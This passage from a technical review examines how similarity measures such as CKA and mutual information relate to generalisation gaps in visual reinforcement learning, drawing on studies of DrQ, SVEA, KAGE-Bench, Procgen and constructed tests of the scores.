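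| CURL | Contrastive loss on image pairs | Mostly below DrQ, far above SODA and SVEA | Often poor |
| PAD | Self-supervised adaptation during the test | Mostly below DrQ | Below SVEA and PIE-G on many tasks |
| SODA | Similar activations for altered views of a state | Small on most tasks | Strong |
| SVEA | Strong image changes with more stable value learning | Small on most tasks | Among the strongest |
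| PIE-G | Encoder pretrained on real photographs | Small on most tasks | Among the strongest |

The last column is based largely on earlier papers, including Yuan, Xue and colleagues' *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced PIE-G. Lyu and colleagues do not report returns for finger-spin, so their results cannot be used to correlate deviation with lost return on that task.

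The rankings roughly agree. On a third task, cartpole-swingup, the three methods that generalise best (SODA, SVEA and PIE-G) also have smaller deviations than the other three (DrQ, CURL and PAD). If deviation were unrelated to generalisation, this would happen by chance once in 20 cases. Further tasks add less evidence than independent tests would, because they compare the same six methods. The methods also differ in many ways besides deviation, and SODA is trained directly to keep deviation small.

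Walker-stand, the fourth task, is more informative because the two deviations sometimes rank the methods differently there. DrQ is compared only with SVEA and PIE-G on this task. With altered colours and with the harder videos, DrQ had the smaller representation deviation but the larger policy deviation. With the easier videos, DrQ had smaller deviations than SVEA on both measures and a higher return (873 compared with 795). *Towards Understanding How to Reduce Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a short version of the same work, covers only walker-walk and finger-spin with the easier videos and calls the results unanimously in line with expectations.

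Lyu and colleagues attribute the exceptions to DrQ's steeper readout, meaning that its actions change more for a given change in activations. On walker-walk test images, the largest ratio of squared action distance to squared activation distance was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G, or slopes of about 4.9 and 2.8. They suggest that policy deviation may be the better measure of the generalisation gap. But a larger policy deviation did not always come with a lower return. With altered colours on walker-stand, DrQ had a larger policy deviation than SVEA and PIE-G, yet Lyu and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of the other two.

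The paper also uses the same ratios as evidence that the readouts have a finite maximum slope. This check could not have failed, because any finite sample of distinct activations has a largest ratio.

The measured deviations also differ from $\varrho$ because $\varrho$ is the largest deviation over all states, while the charts show squared distances averaged along recorded trajectories. A policy that deviates sharply at one critical moment and nowhere else would have a low average but might still fail the episode.

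### The gap as a difference between two state policies

An exact account of a visual gap leaves out the hidden activations altogether. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, study a platform game in which the appearance can change while the dynamics and rewards stay the same. Let $\xi$ be a visual configuration, such as a particular background, and $O_\xi(\cdot \mid s)$ the distribution of images that the game draws for the underlying state $s$. For a policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ that chooses action $a$ from image $o$, the induced state policy is

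$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \int \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(do \mid s)$$

This is the probability of each action in state $s$, averaged over the images the game might show there. If each state has only one image, it is the policy's action probabilities for that image.

The next state and the reward depend on the current state and the action, not on the image. Running $\pi$ with appearance $\xi$ therefore produces the same distribution of states and actions as running $\pi_\xi$ with direct access to the states. If the game has appearance $\xi$ in training and $\xi'$ in the test, it follows that

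$$J_{train} - J_{test} = J(\pi_\xi) - J(\pi_{\xi'})$$

where the right-hand side contains the returns of the two induced state policies in the underlying game. The gap equals the difference in return between two policies in the same game.

Suppose a new background changes the hidden activations but leaves the action probabilities the same in every state the policy reaches. The two induced policies then behave identically, so the gap in return is zero, regardless of how far the activations moved or their CKA or cosine similarity. A change in grouping can lower the return only by changing the policy's action probabilities.

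The theorem applies to policies that respond only to the current image. In a network with memory, a different background might leave the current action unchanged but alter the stored activations, and so change a later action. For such a network, one would have to compare action probabilities over whole histories of observations.

A change in action probabilities does not always lower the return either. A standard identity in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, shows which changes do. Let $A(s,a)$ be the return that the policy with the training appearance would gain by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then continuing as usual, compared with its usual behaviour throughout. Then

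$$J_{train} - J_{test} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{test}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where the average runs over episodes with the new appearance. An altered action adds to the gap only if the policy reaches the state during the test and the action is worse there than its usual behaviour. Policy deviation as Lyu and colleagues measure it has no such weighting. It also uses states from training episodes, so it leaves out any unfamiliar situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

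### How large the gaps are for different visual changes

KAGE-Bench has 34 pairs of configurations, each with one visual change between training and test. Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO on single images for 25 million steps, with ten random seeds per pair. An episode counts as a success if the agent covers nearly the full distance.

| What changes | Pairs | Success, training | Success, test | Relative loss of success | Relative loss of distance |
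|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness and hue | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Layout colour | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% | 2.4% |

The ranking depends partly on how strong a change the researchers chose in each category, and they warn against treating it as a general order of difficulty. The last two columns show that after a change of layout colour, the agent still covers 96% of its former distance but loses almost two thirds of its successes. Its behaviour may be nearly unchanged in most states but wrong at a few obstacles. An average deviation over all states would largely miss this pattern.

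The background results also distinguish two possible causes of failure: a spurious correlation learned in training, and an unfamiliar background that disturbs the processing of relevant features. A policy trained only on black backgrounds lost 98.9% of its success on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, while one trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 18.8%. Because the first policy's training background was always black, its colour cannot have predicted the right action, and the policy cannot have learned a rule such as "on blue, move down". Its actions still depend on background colour, but its failure fits the second cause.

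When the test backgrounds were images, the loss again depended on the training backgrounds. A policy trained on black alone lost 93.3% of its success on a set of 128 images. A policy trained on one image lost 9.6% on another image, and one trained on three images lost nothing.

The researchers calculated the published gaps from each training run's highest training score and highest test score, which may come from versions of the policy at different points in training. The version with the highest training score can have a test score no higher than the run's maximum, so its gap is at least as large as the published one.

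Success rate alone can also be misleading. A fixed policy that always runs right and jumps succeeds in 59% of episodes without using the image, which is better than PPO's average after a change of background, layout colour, lighting or filter. The fixed policy has no generalisation gap, but its return is about −5,000, far below that of the trained policies, because each jump carries a penalty.

The researchers also tested methods for making policies robust on the eight hardest pairs. Covering random parts of the training images with coloured patches helped PPO on seven pairs, though large gaps remained. CURL, DrQ and SVEA did not learn the game. The researchers attribute this failure to augmentations that move or resize the picture, since a player needs exact screen positions to time a jump. If they are right, training a policy to be insensitive to such changes can remove information that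 the task requires.

### Information about the training level

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measure irrelevant information in hidden activations with mutual information instead of distance. The mutual information $I(Z;L)$ measures how much the activations $Z$ reveal about the identity $L$ of the current training level (the environment variant, in this report's terms). It is zero if the activations reveal nothing about the level. If all levels are equally common, its maximum is the logarithm of the number of levels, reached when the activations identify the level with certainty.

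The researchers study algorithms with two outputs. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates future return during training. For the actor's activations $Z_A$ they prove that

$$J_{train} - J_{all} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A; L)}$$

where $J_{all}$ is the average return over the whole distribution of levels, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ is the width of the range in which returns can lie. With 200 training levels, even activations that identify every level give a bound of only about $0.23D$, because $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$.

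This result assumes that the training levels are a random sample from the distribution used to test the policy. It therefore does not cover the coloured cross, where the white test background never occurs in training. Scores such as CKA between chosen backgrounds do not need this assumption, but they give no bound.

As with representation deviation, a low value guarantees a small gap, but a high value does not prove that the gap is large. Garcin and colleagues write that high mutual information between the representation and the level implies overfitting, but their own assembly-line example shows why the amount alone cannot establish this. The agent must accept good parts and reject defective ones, and the most compressed representation that allows perfect decisions has two states, "accept" and "reject". Suppose 20% of parts are defective in one level and 40% in another, and both levels are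 equally common. The "reject" state is then more likely to occur in the second level, so the mutual information is about 0.035 bits, even though the policy makes no mistakes in either level.

### Separate networks for actor and critic

The actor and the critic can share their early layers or have separate ones. Garcin and colleagues compared the two designs on Procgen. The table shows how much the information in PPO's activations changed when they replaced the shared layers with separate ones.

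| What the activations reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level it is | −20% | +35% |
| The future return | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states follow each other | −96% | +324% |

The critic needs information about the level because future return depends on the rest of the level, while the actor needs only enough information to choose the next action. Halvagal and colleagues found a related difference in their maze, where a network trained to predict returns grouped states of equal value and PPO grouped states by action.

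A network whose actor and critic share layers may group states by level or colour in a way that helps the critic's predictions but has no effect on the actions. Evidence about the policy should therefore come from layers that only the actor uses, or from the action probabilities.

The actor's 37% increase in information about future return is surprising, since the separate design no longer trains the actor's layers to predict return. Garcin and colleagues attribute the increase to the data: the critic still influences which actions the actor learns, and the agent then collects observations that contain more information about return. The fraction of this available information that reached the actor's activations did not change significantly. Someone who analysed only the activations would have attributed the increase to the network instead of its inputs. Changed behaviour affected Liu and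 Borisyuk's route scores in a similar way.

### Changing the representation with an added objective

Comparing existing methods does not show whether the representation causes the difference in return. A stronger test is to change the representation deliberately and measure the return. Garcin and colleagues did this by adding training objectives to the actor in PPO and two related algorithms, PPG and DCPG.

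The MICo objective, which arranges activations by differences in state value, usually increased information about the level and generally lowered performance. Training the actor to predict the dynamics usually reduced level information and tended to improve performance in PPG and DCPG, but not in PPO. These results fit the idea that level information is harmful.

In other results, the measured quantities did not track performance. Data augmentation improved training and test scores in all three algorithms while barely changing any of the measured quantities. Predicting the advantage of each action tended to reduce the information in the activations but had no noticeable effect on performance. PPG also trains the actor's layers to predict returns, and these extra updates increased the actor's information about the level, yet PPG performs better than PPO.

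Garcin and colleagues suggest that the kind of information matters more than the amount. For any quantity $Y$, such as the future return, they write

$$I(Z;Y) = I(Z;Y \mid L) + \big[I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid Y)\big]$$

The first term is information about $Y$ that remains useful within every level, and the bracket is information that depends on knowing the level. Changing the batch size in PPG improved performance only when batches were large and varied, and such batches should favour the first term. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the training data along with the representation.

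Some researchers instead aim for a Markov representation, in which the current activations and action are enough to predict the next activations and the reward. The coarsest such representation merges as many states as possible without losing this property, so it should discard a background colour that affects neither dynamics nor reward. Garcin and colleagues prove that activations have the Markov property if they preserve all information about the action between successive states and about which states follow each other. In their experiments, the sum of these two kinds of information had no significant correlation with performance. A policy can perform well without all of this information, as in the assembly-line example, where "accept" and "reject" are enough to choose every action but give no information about the next part.

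### Feature extraction or action choice?

When a policy fails on a new background, engineers may want to know whether to repair the encoder or the readout. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to divide the loss between them. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return a policy obtains. For a policy with encoder $\phi_0$ and readout $\pi_0$, whose return is $V(\phi_0, \pi_0)$, they define

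$$R_{rec} = \max_{\phi,\pi} V(\phi,\pi) - \max_{\pi} V(\phi_0,\pi)$$

$$R_{dec} = \max_{\pi} V(\phi_0,\pi) - V(\phi_0,\pi_0)$$

Total regret is the sum of recognition regret $R_{rec}$, the lost return that no readout of the given activations could recover, and decision regret $R_{dec}$, the lost return that a better readout could recover.

One worked example has three states, one of which gives a reward. The best possible discounted return is 4.263. An encoder that assigns a random state label 10% of the time lowers the best attainable return to 3.992, and this loss of 0.271 is the recognition regret. Adding a readout that acts at random 10% of the time lowers the return to 3.680, and this further loss of 0.312 is the decision regret.

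Hüyük and colleagues estimated decision regret and recognition regret in a real network by freezing the encoder and retraining the readout. They tested the method on grid mazes and Pong with faults they introduced themselves. Forcing the agent to take random actions produced mainly decision regret, while hiding random pixels from a trained agent produced mainly recognition regret.

Two kinds of representation can lead to poor generalisation. An over-specific representation contains irrelevant features as well as the necessary ones, so recognition regret is low, but the readout may treat equivalent situations differently and incur decision regret. An under-specific representation contains only features that happened to predict success in training, such as landmarks instead of obstacles. If the landmarks change, no readout can choose well, so recognition regret is high.

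Both kinds of representation might group states by background in a similarity matrix, but only the over-specific one also contains what the task requires. In the constructed example, two policies lost the same two goals, but the one with the colour-sensitive readout has only decision regret, while the one whose horizontal coordinate got stuck has only recognition regret.

However, the split does not show which part of the network caused the loss. If a new background swaps left and right in the hidden activations, a readout retrained on that background can swap them back. All the loss then counts as decision regret, even though the encoder caused the swap and the readout had worked before.

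The order of the calculation also affects whether a failure counts against the encoder or the readout. Hüyük and colleagues fix the encoder and look for the best readout. Fixing the colour-sensitive readout and looking for the best encoder would also recover the full return, because a new encoder could set the colour coordinate to zero, but the same failure would then count against the encoder. Recognition regret is therefore best understood as a test of whether the activations still contain enough information to act well. Estimates of it can be too high if the new readout is undertrained, because the return it misses also counts against the encoder.

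## Procgen games: comparing training levels with held-out levels

Most of the comparisons so far used scenes that researchers could render twice, changing only the appearance. Procgen, the set of video games on which Garcin and colleagues measured information about the training level, doesn't allow this in its standard form. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes its 16 games. In each, the agent sees a 64 × 64-pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions, and a program generates every level from a numerical seed. In the easy mode, researchers usually train on 200 levels and test on the full range. In the hard mode, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap.

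*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) explains that the seed sets a level's background as well as its layout and objects. The gap in return between training and held-out levels therefore does not show whether relevant or irrelevant features caused it.

### Returns compared with random play

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that the generalization gap is hard to interpret without a random floor, the return of a policy that picks every action at random on the same levels. Keshari trained PPO on eight games for 8 million steps, continued training on three of them to 25 million, and tested each policy under two action rules. The sampled rule draws actions from the policy's probabilities, as in training, and the greedy rule always takes the most probable action.

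| Game and training length | Levels | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner, 8 million steps | Training | 1.24 | 7.48 | 1.21 |
| | Held-out | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist, 8 million steps | Training | 3.54 | 4.42 | 1.16 |
| | Held-out | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Heist, 25 million steps | Training | 3.54 | 6.94 | 3.55 |
| | Held-out | 3.15 | 3.00 | 0.92 |

In miner, the sampled policy does much better than random play on held-out levels, while the greedy policy does worse. In heist, longer training raised the sampled policy's gap between training and held-out returns from 1.54 to 3.94, but its held-out return stayed indistinguishable from that of random play. Looking for the background feature that disrupts a generally useful skill makes sense only if the policy has such a skill, and the held-out return in heist gives no evidence of one.

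Entropy, which measures how spread out the action probabilities are, can also be misleading because many of the 15 actions do the same thing. In fruitbot, for example, they have only four distinct effects. Across the eight games, 32% to 66% of the entropy came from probability spread over actions with identical effects. The action probabilities can therefore differ between backgrounds even though the agent behaves the same way.

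### A CKA score without matching rows

Keshari also compared two image encoders. IMPALA is a standard convolutional network for these games, and FPN is a variant that combines image features from three scales. For each encoder, the study computed linear CKA between its representations of 1,024 observations from training levels and 1,024 different observations from held-out levels. CKA requires row $i$ of one matrix to correspond to row $i$ of the other, but these observations were not paired. Keshari states in the appendix that the result does not measure how specific the representation is to the training levels.

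The scores were still far above the permutation null. The statistic $z$ is the difference between the observed score and the average shuffled score, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. Averaged over seeds, $z$ ranged from 13 to 86. Even a small score can have a large $z$. On starpilot, a flying and shooting game, both encoders scored only 0.020, but shuffling reduced this to 0.001 or 0.002.

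To find out why the original row order mattered, Keshari ran a 2 × 2 control with 512 observations per set. The control varied whether training observations were compared with held-out observations or other training observations, and whether rows were matched by timestep (the number of steps since the episode began) or shuffled.

| Game and encoder | Held-out, matched timesteps | Training, matched timesteps | Held-out, shuffled | Training, shuffled |
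|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot, IMPALA | 0.259 | 0.251 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Fruitbot, FPN | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Starpilot, IMPALA | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Starpilot, FPN | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

If the network represented training levels in a special way, training observations should align better with each other than with held-out ones. On fruitbot, the two matched scores are nearly the same for IMPALA, and for FPN they differ by much less than shuffling changed them. Shuffling cut the fruitbot scores by a factor of 5.6 to 7.0. The score therefore depended on the time within the episode, not on the level set. The starpilot scores are too small to provide much further evidence, and for IMPALA the two matched scores are only roughly equal.

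These controls also had little generalisation gap. After 8 million steps, the sampled gap was 1.22 on fruitbot, about 5% of the training return, and −0.23 on starpilot, indistinguishable from zero. Even a valid score on these two games could therefore have provided little evidence about the cause of a large gap.

### Why activations might follow the timestep

One possible reason is that PPO usually uses the same early layers for the policy and for predicting future return. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, plotted these predictions over episodes of CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper. The predicted return rose almost linearly with the timestep when PPO was trained on 200 levels, but not when it was trained on 10,000.

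They suggest that the network recognises individual training levels, partly by their backgrounds, and has memorised how long each one lasts. In their example from Ninja, two levels start with equivalent situations on different backgrounds, but PPO takes 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. The network predicts a higher return at the start of the shorter level, although the best first action is the same in both.

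This memorisation is unlikely to account for the fruitbot scores. A pattern tied to memorised training levels should be weaker on held-out levels, but for IMPALA the match with held-out observations was just as close. The scores may instead arise because the images themselves change in a similar way as episodes progress. Computing the same scores on raw pixels or on an untrained network would test this, but Keshari reports neither.

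Information about time also need not harm the policy. Raileanu and Fergus's DAAC method uses separate networks for the policy and the return prediction. Their second method, IDAAC, adds a loss that makes it hard to tell from the policy's activations which of two observations came first. On held-out levels, DAAC averaged 162.3% of PPO's score and IDAAC 163.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

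### What the permutation null does and does not exclude

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a general procedure for judging similarity scores by permutation. After $m$ random shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores} \ge \text{observed score}\}}{m + 1}$$

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. A researcher who searches many layers and reports the highest score has to repeat the same search after every shuffle, because the highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one.

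This p-value is guaranteed to be valid only if the rows are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the rows would be equally likely if there were no real relationship. Observations from an episode violate this because they come in a fixed order and neighbouring ones look alike. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples need restricted permutations that preserve such dependence. In Procgen, one could shuffle whole episodes and leave the timesteps within them in place. The train-versus-test scores would probably not differ much from the scores under these shuffles, since the training episodes were paired with held-out episodes arbitrarily.

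### The score expected from a random pairing

The average of the shuffled scores follows from a short calculation. Let $K_c = HKH$ and $L_c = HLH$ be the centred kernel matrices. Averaging $L_c$ over all possible row orders makes all its diagonal entries equal and all its other entries equal. The rows still sum to zero, so the average matrix must be $\frac{\mathrm{tr}(L_c)}{n-1}H$. Shuffling does not change the denominator of CKA. The expected score is therefore

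$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_c)\,\mathrm{tr}(L_c)}{(n-1)\,\|K_c\|_F\,\|L_c\|_F} = \frac{\sqrt{PR_X\,PR_Y}}{n-1}$$

where $PR$ is the participation ratio,

$$PR_X = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of $X$, which give the variance of the activations along each of their main directions. The participation ratio is an effective number of directions. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and equals the number of units if the activations vary equally in every direction. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is $6^2/18 = 2$.

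The formula is older than CKA. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, credit it to a 1995 paper on the RV coefficient. Murphy and colleagues identify the RV coefficient as the same measure as linear CKA.

The layer with four goal locations from the worked case gives an exact check. After centring, the activations on each background vary equally along two directions, so both participation ratios are 2 and, with $n = 4$, the expected score is $2/3$. Eight of the 24 possible row orders gave a CKA of 1 and the other sixteen gave 0.5, so the average is $(8 + 8)/24 = 2/3$, matching the expected score.

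For IMPALA on fruitbot, the participation ratio is 22.6. Using this value for both sets gives $22.6/1023 = 0.022$, close to the 0.023 found by shuffling. If the 256 units of IMPALA's output were independent random numbers, the approximation of Murphy and colleagues would give a score of 0.20 for 1,024 observations, about nine times the shuffled value. The baseline depends on how many directions the activations vary in, so the layer's width is a poor guide to it.

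Random noise can therefore also raise ordinary CKA, because it spreads the activations over more directions. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a case with activations averaged over tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), where adding noise increased ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

### How much of the difference between encoders remains

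On fruitbot, the original train-versus-test score was 0.144 for IMPALA and 0.042 for FPN. This gap doesn't show that IMPALA treats unfamiliar levels much more like familiar ones, because IMPALA's activations use about three times as many directions, which would raise its score even under random pairing. When Keshari divided each score by its own null, the score under random pairing, the difference shrank from 3.44-fold to 1.14-fold. The ratios for the three seeds were 1.18, 0.95 and 1.48. FPN scored higher in one of them, so the three seeds cannot establish a difference.

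The result also depends on the form of the correction. Gröger and colleagues subtract a baseline instead of dividing by it:

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the observed score and $\tau$ a threshold that unrelated data exceed at most 5% of the time. With the average shuffled score in place of $\tau$, which Keshari does not report, the corrected values are about 0.12 for IMPALA and 0.03 for FPN, still more than a threefold difference. Division has a drawback of its own, because a perfect match would score about 45 times the null for IMPALA and 138 times for FPN. Neither correction makes the comparison valid, since the rows still match only in time. On heist, merely changing how the observations were collected altered the score by a factor of 4.6 for IMPALA and 6.3 for FPN.

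### Rendering one state on several backgrounds

Rendering the same game state in several variants produces matched observations that can be compared. Raileanu and Fergus took 1,000 observations from 20 training levels and rendered each one with ten other backgrounds. They measured how much changing the background altered the action probabilities and the last vector the policy computes before them.

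In Ninja, Jumper and Climber, the vectors moved less for DAAC and IDAAC than for PPO and PPG trained on the same 200 levels. The change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between the methods. Raileanu and Fergus call that part of the analysis inconclusive because some actions are interchangeable. Keshari found equivalent actions by copying a game state, trying every action from it and grouping the actions with identical results. Adding up the probabilities within each group before comparing backgrounds would remove differences that have no effect on the game.

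More stable activations did not reliably go with a smaller gap between training and held-out returns. On Jumper, PPO's average return fell from 8.3 on training levels to 5.9 on held-out ones, and IDAAC's fell from 8.7 to 6.3, a loss of 2.4 each. On Climber, IDAAC lost 1.9 and PPO only 1.3, although IDAAC had higher returns on both sets. PPG lost 7.4 there, which fits the expected pattern better. Held-out levels also have new layouts, so stability under a change of background could explain only part of these losses.

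*Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found closer agreement between the measures. It compared three methods over all of Procgen by replacing the background of training observations with one from another game. PPO's action probabilities changed the most, and its trajectories were cycle-consistent across backgrounds in 20.5% of cases. UCB-DrAC, which selects image alterations automatically during training, had the smallest change, 27.7% consistency, and a held-out return about 40% higher than PPO's. However, UCB-DrAC's training directly penalises changes in the action probabilities when an image is altered, so the small change partly just shows that the training worked.

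Exact pairs also share a timestep, so a high CKA between them may come from time alone. The right baseline pairs each original observation with a re-rendered observation of a different state at the same timestep. For IMPALA on fruitbot, matching only timesteps gave a CKA of about 0.26, compared with 0.04 for a full shuffle. A paired score of 0.26 with the same number of observations would be no evidence that the network recognises the same situation on a new background.

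The returns can be separated in a similar way. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) modified Procgen to test policies on the training levels with unseen backgrounds, and on unseen levels with the training backgrounds. A test with both changes would show whether their effects add up. *C-Procgen* (2023) gives researchers direct control over more than 200 game settings, including map size and the agent's speed, which standard Procgen ties to the level number.

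### When no matching states exist

If the game cannot render the same state twice, a researcher has no matched pairs to compare but can still test whether the network separates training observations from held-out ones. The researcher puts both sets into one similarity matrix and compares pairs from the same set with pairs from different sets, using only pairs with the same timestep and different levels. This does not test whether the network recognises corresponding situations.

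A small classifier can test the same thing by predicting from the activations whether an observation comes from one of the policy's training levels. The classifier must be tested on levels it has not seen, or it could succeed by memorising their appearance. Since the same generator produces both sets, a classifier given raw images from unseen levels should do little better than chance. Success from the activations but not from the images would suggest that training changed how the network represents familiar levels. The agent also has to behave the same way in both sets, for example by taking random actions, because a policy that fails early on held-out levels reaches different parts of the game.

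Averages can sometimes replace individual pairs, as with the image classes of Kempf and colleagues. In a maze game, row $i$ might contain the average activation at a given distance from the goal, computed separately for training and held-out levels. The label used for averaging determines what the score can show. Averaging by timestep would reproduce the problem on fruitbot. Distance from the goal also tends to shrink as an episode goes on, so the averages should combine observations from similar timesteps.

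## Constructed tests of the similarity scores themselves

Keshari's Procgen scores were hard to interpret because the rows of the two matrices did not match. A score can mislead even when every state is correctly paired. To find out when, researchers construct cases where they already know the right answer. They may change activations in a way that cannot affect the output and check whether the score stays high, or delete information that the task needs and check whether the score falls.

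### Moving one state or a subset of states

Davari and colleagues take an activation matrix $X$ with centred columns and make an altered copy. In the copy, a subset $S$ of the states stays where it is, and all other states move a distance $c$ in the same direction $v$. If the weights of the next layer are orthogonal to $v$, this move has no effect on the network's output. Yet as $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

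$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\|x\|^2}\;\sqrt{PR_X}$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of states in $S$, $\bar{x}_S$ is their average activation vector, the mean runs over all states, and $PR_X$ is the participation ratio.

The proof begins by centring the copy. This leaves each state in $S$ displaced by $-(1-\rho)c$ along $v$ and every other state by $\rho c$. Let $u$ be the list of these displacements divided by $c$. When $c$ is large, the copy's kernel matrix is approximately $c^2uu^{\top}$, which records only whether a state belongs to $S$. The factor $c^2$ cancels, so with $K = XX^{\top}$ the score approaches

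$$\frac{u^{\top}Ku}{\|u\|^2\,\|K\|_F}$$

The numerator is $n^2\rho^2(1-\rho)^2$ times the squared distance between the averages of the two groups, and $\|u\|^2$ is $n\rho(1-\rho)$. Because $X$ is centred, the average of the moved states in the original is $-\rho\,\bar{x}_S/(1-\rho)$. $\|K\|_F$ equals $n$ times the mean squared length divided by $\sqrt{PR_X}$. Substituting these values gives the limit above.

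Moving a single state far enough can make two otherwise identical sets of activations look unrelated. If that state's original squared length was average, the similarity score approaches $\sqrt{PR_X}/(n-1)$, which is 0.005 for $n = 1{,}001$ states and a participation ratio $PR_X$ of 25. A random pairing has the same expected score, because in the limit the copy with the outlier varies along only one direction and has a participation ratio of 1.

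Davari and colleagues tested CKA with two clouds of 10,000 random points each in 1,000 dimensions. They moved one cloud, keeping the clouds separate and preserving all distances within each. CKA between the original and moved versions quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for these clouds. They then took an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures and moved whole classes without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to about 0, although a single linear classifier could label both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for just one picture also lowered CKA drastically, but only over a much longer distance.

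The same can happen with background colours. CKA stays at 1 if a colour shifts all states equally, but falls if the colour adds a response in only some situations. In the constructed layer with four goal locations, suppose that red makes an additional unit respond when the goal is at the top right. As this response grows, CKA between blue and red falls towards $\sqrt{2}/3$, or 0.47, but the policy acts exactly as before because the readout ignores the unit.

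Recomputing the score without the few states farthest from the average exposes single outliers but not the displacement of a large subset, and it may discard the state in which the policy fails. A narrow radial basis function kernel was unaffected in the experiment with two clouds. However, it captures only relationships between close neighbours, which may be trivial, and Davari and colleagues found it much less informative than wider kernels. One can also count how many nearest neighbours each state shares between the two sets, which makes the distance to an outlier hardly matter. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* uses this count only as a secondary check, because it is sensitive to sampling noise and depends on how many neighbours are included.

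### Training a network to reach a chosen score

CKA can also be changed on purpose. Davari and colleagues continued training an image classifier to bring the CKA between its layers to chosen values while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. They then tested it on ordinary pictures and on pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions.

| Target for CKA between layers | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, corrupted pictures |
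|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 66.0% |
| First and last layer as similar as possible | 85.4% | 65.7% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 66.0% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% | 65.5% |

Researchers could even make the heat map of scores resemble a Christmas tree while accuracy stayed at 85.5%. In the network with similar layers, training had moved part of one class far from all other pictures in the last hidden layer, although no one had specified this shift.

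These experiments used the unbiased estimate of HSIC, so debiasing does not prevent such manipulation. Debiasing corrects the inflated scores that come from using few states. However, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that the denominator of debiased CKA remains biased when the recorded units are a small sample of a larger population. This matters less for policy networks than for brain recordings, because researchers can usually record every unit in a layer of a policy network.

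Some methods for training robust policies, such as DILL, reward similarity across backgrounds almost directly. The similarity scores of policies trained this way therefore call for the same caution, even though nobody is likely to train a policy to produce a misleading heat map.

High scores can also arise without manipulation. Davari and colleagues compared a classifier trained on correct labels with one that had memorised random labels and one with random weights. CKA between their early layers was high, yet linear classifiers trained on those layers differed in accuracy. Davari and colleagues do not reject linear CKA, since some of the problematic changes may be rare in practice. They recommend using several measures and stating what kind of similarity each captures. Agreement between measures is weak evidence of similarity, however, if the measures share a fault.

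### Deleting information that the task needs

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked whether similarity scores change when a representation loses useful information. They deleted principal components (the directions along which the activations vary) from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those of least variance. After each deletion, they trained a linear classifier to judge a sentence's sentiment from what remained. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the score more than retraining the network with another random seed did.

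| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%. CKA therefore did not detect the loss of more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. PWCCA, a weighted average of correlations between matched directions, was by contrast too sensitive to the random seed. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two networks with different seeds was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

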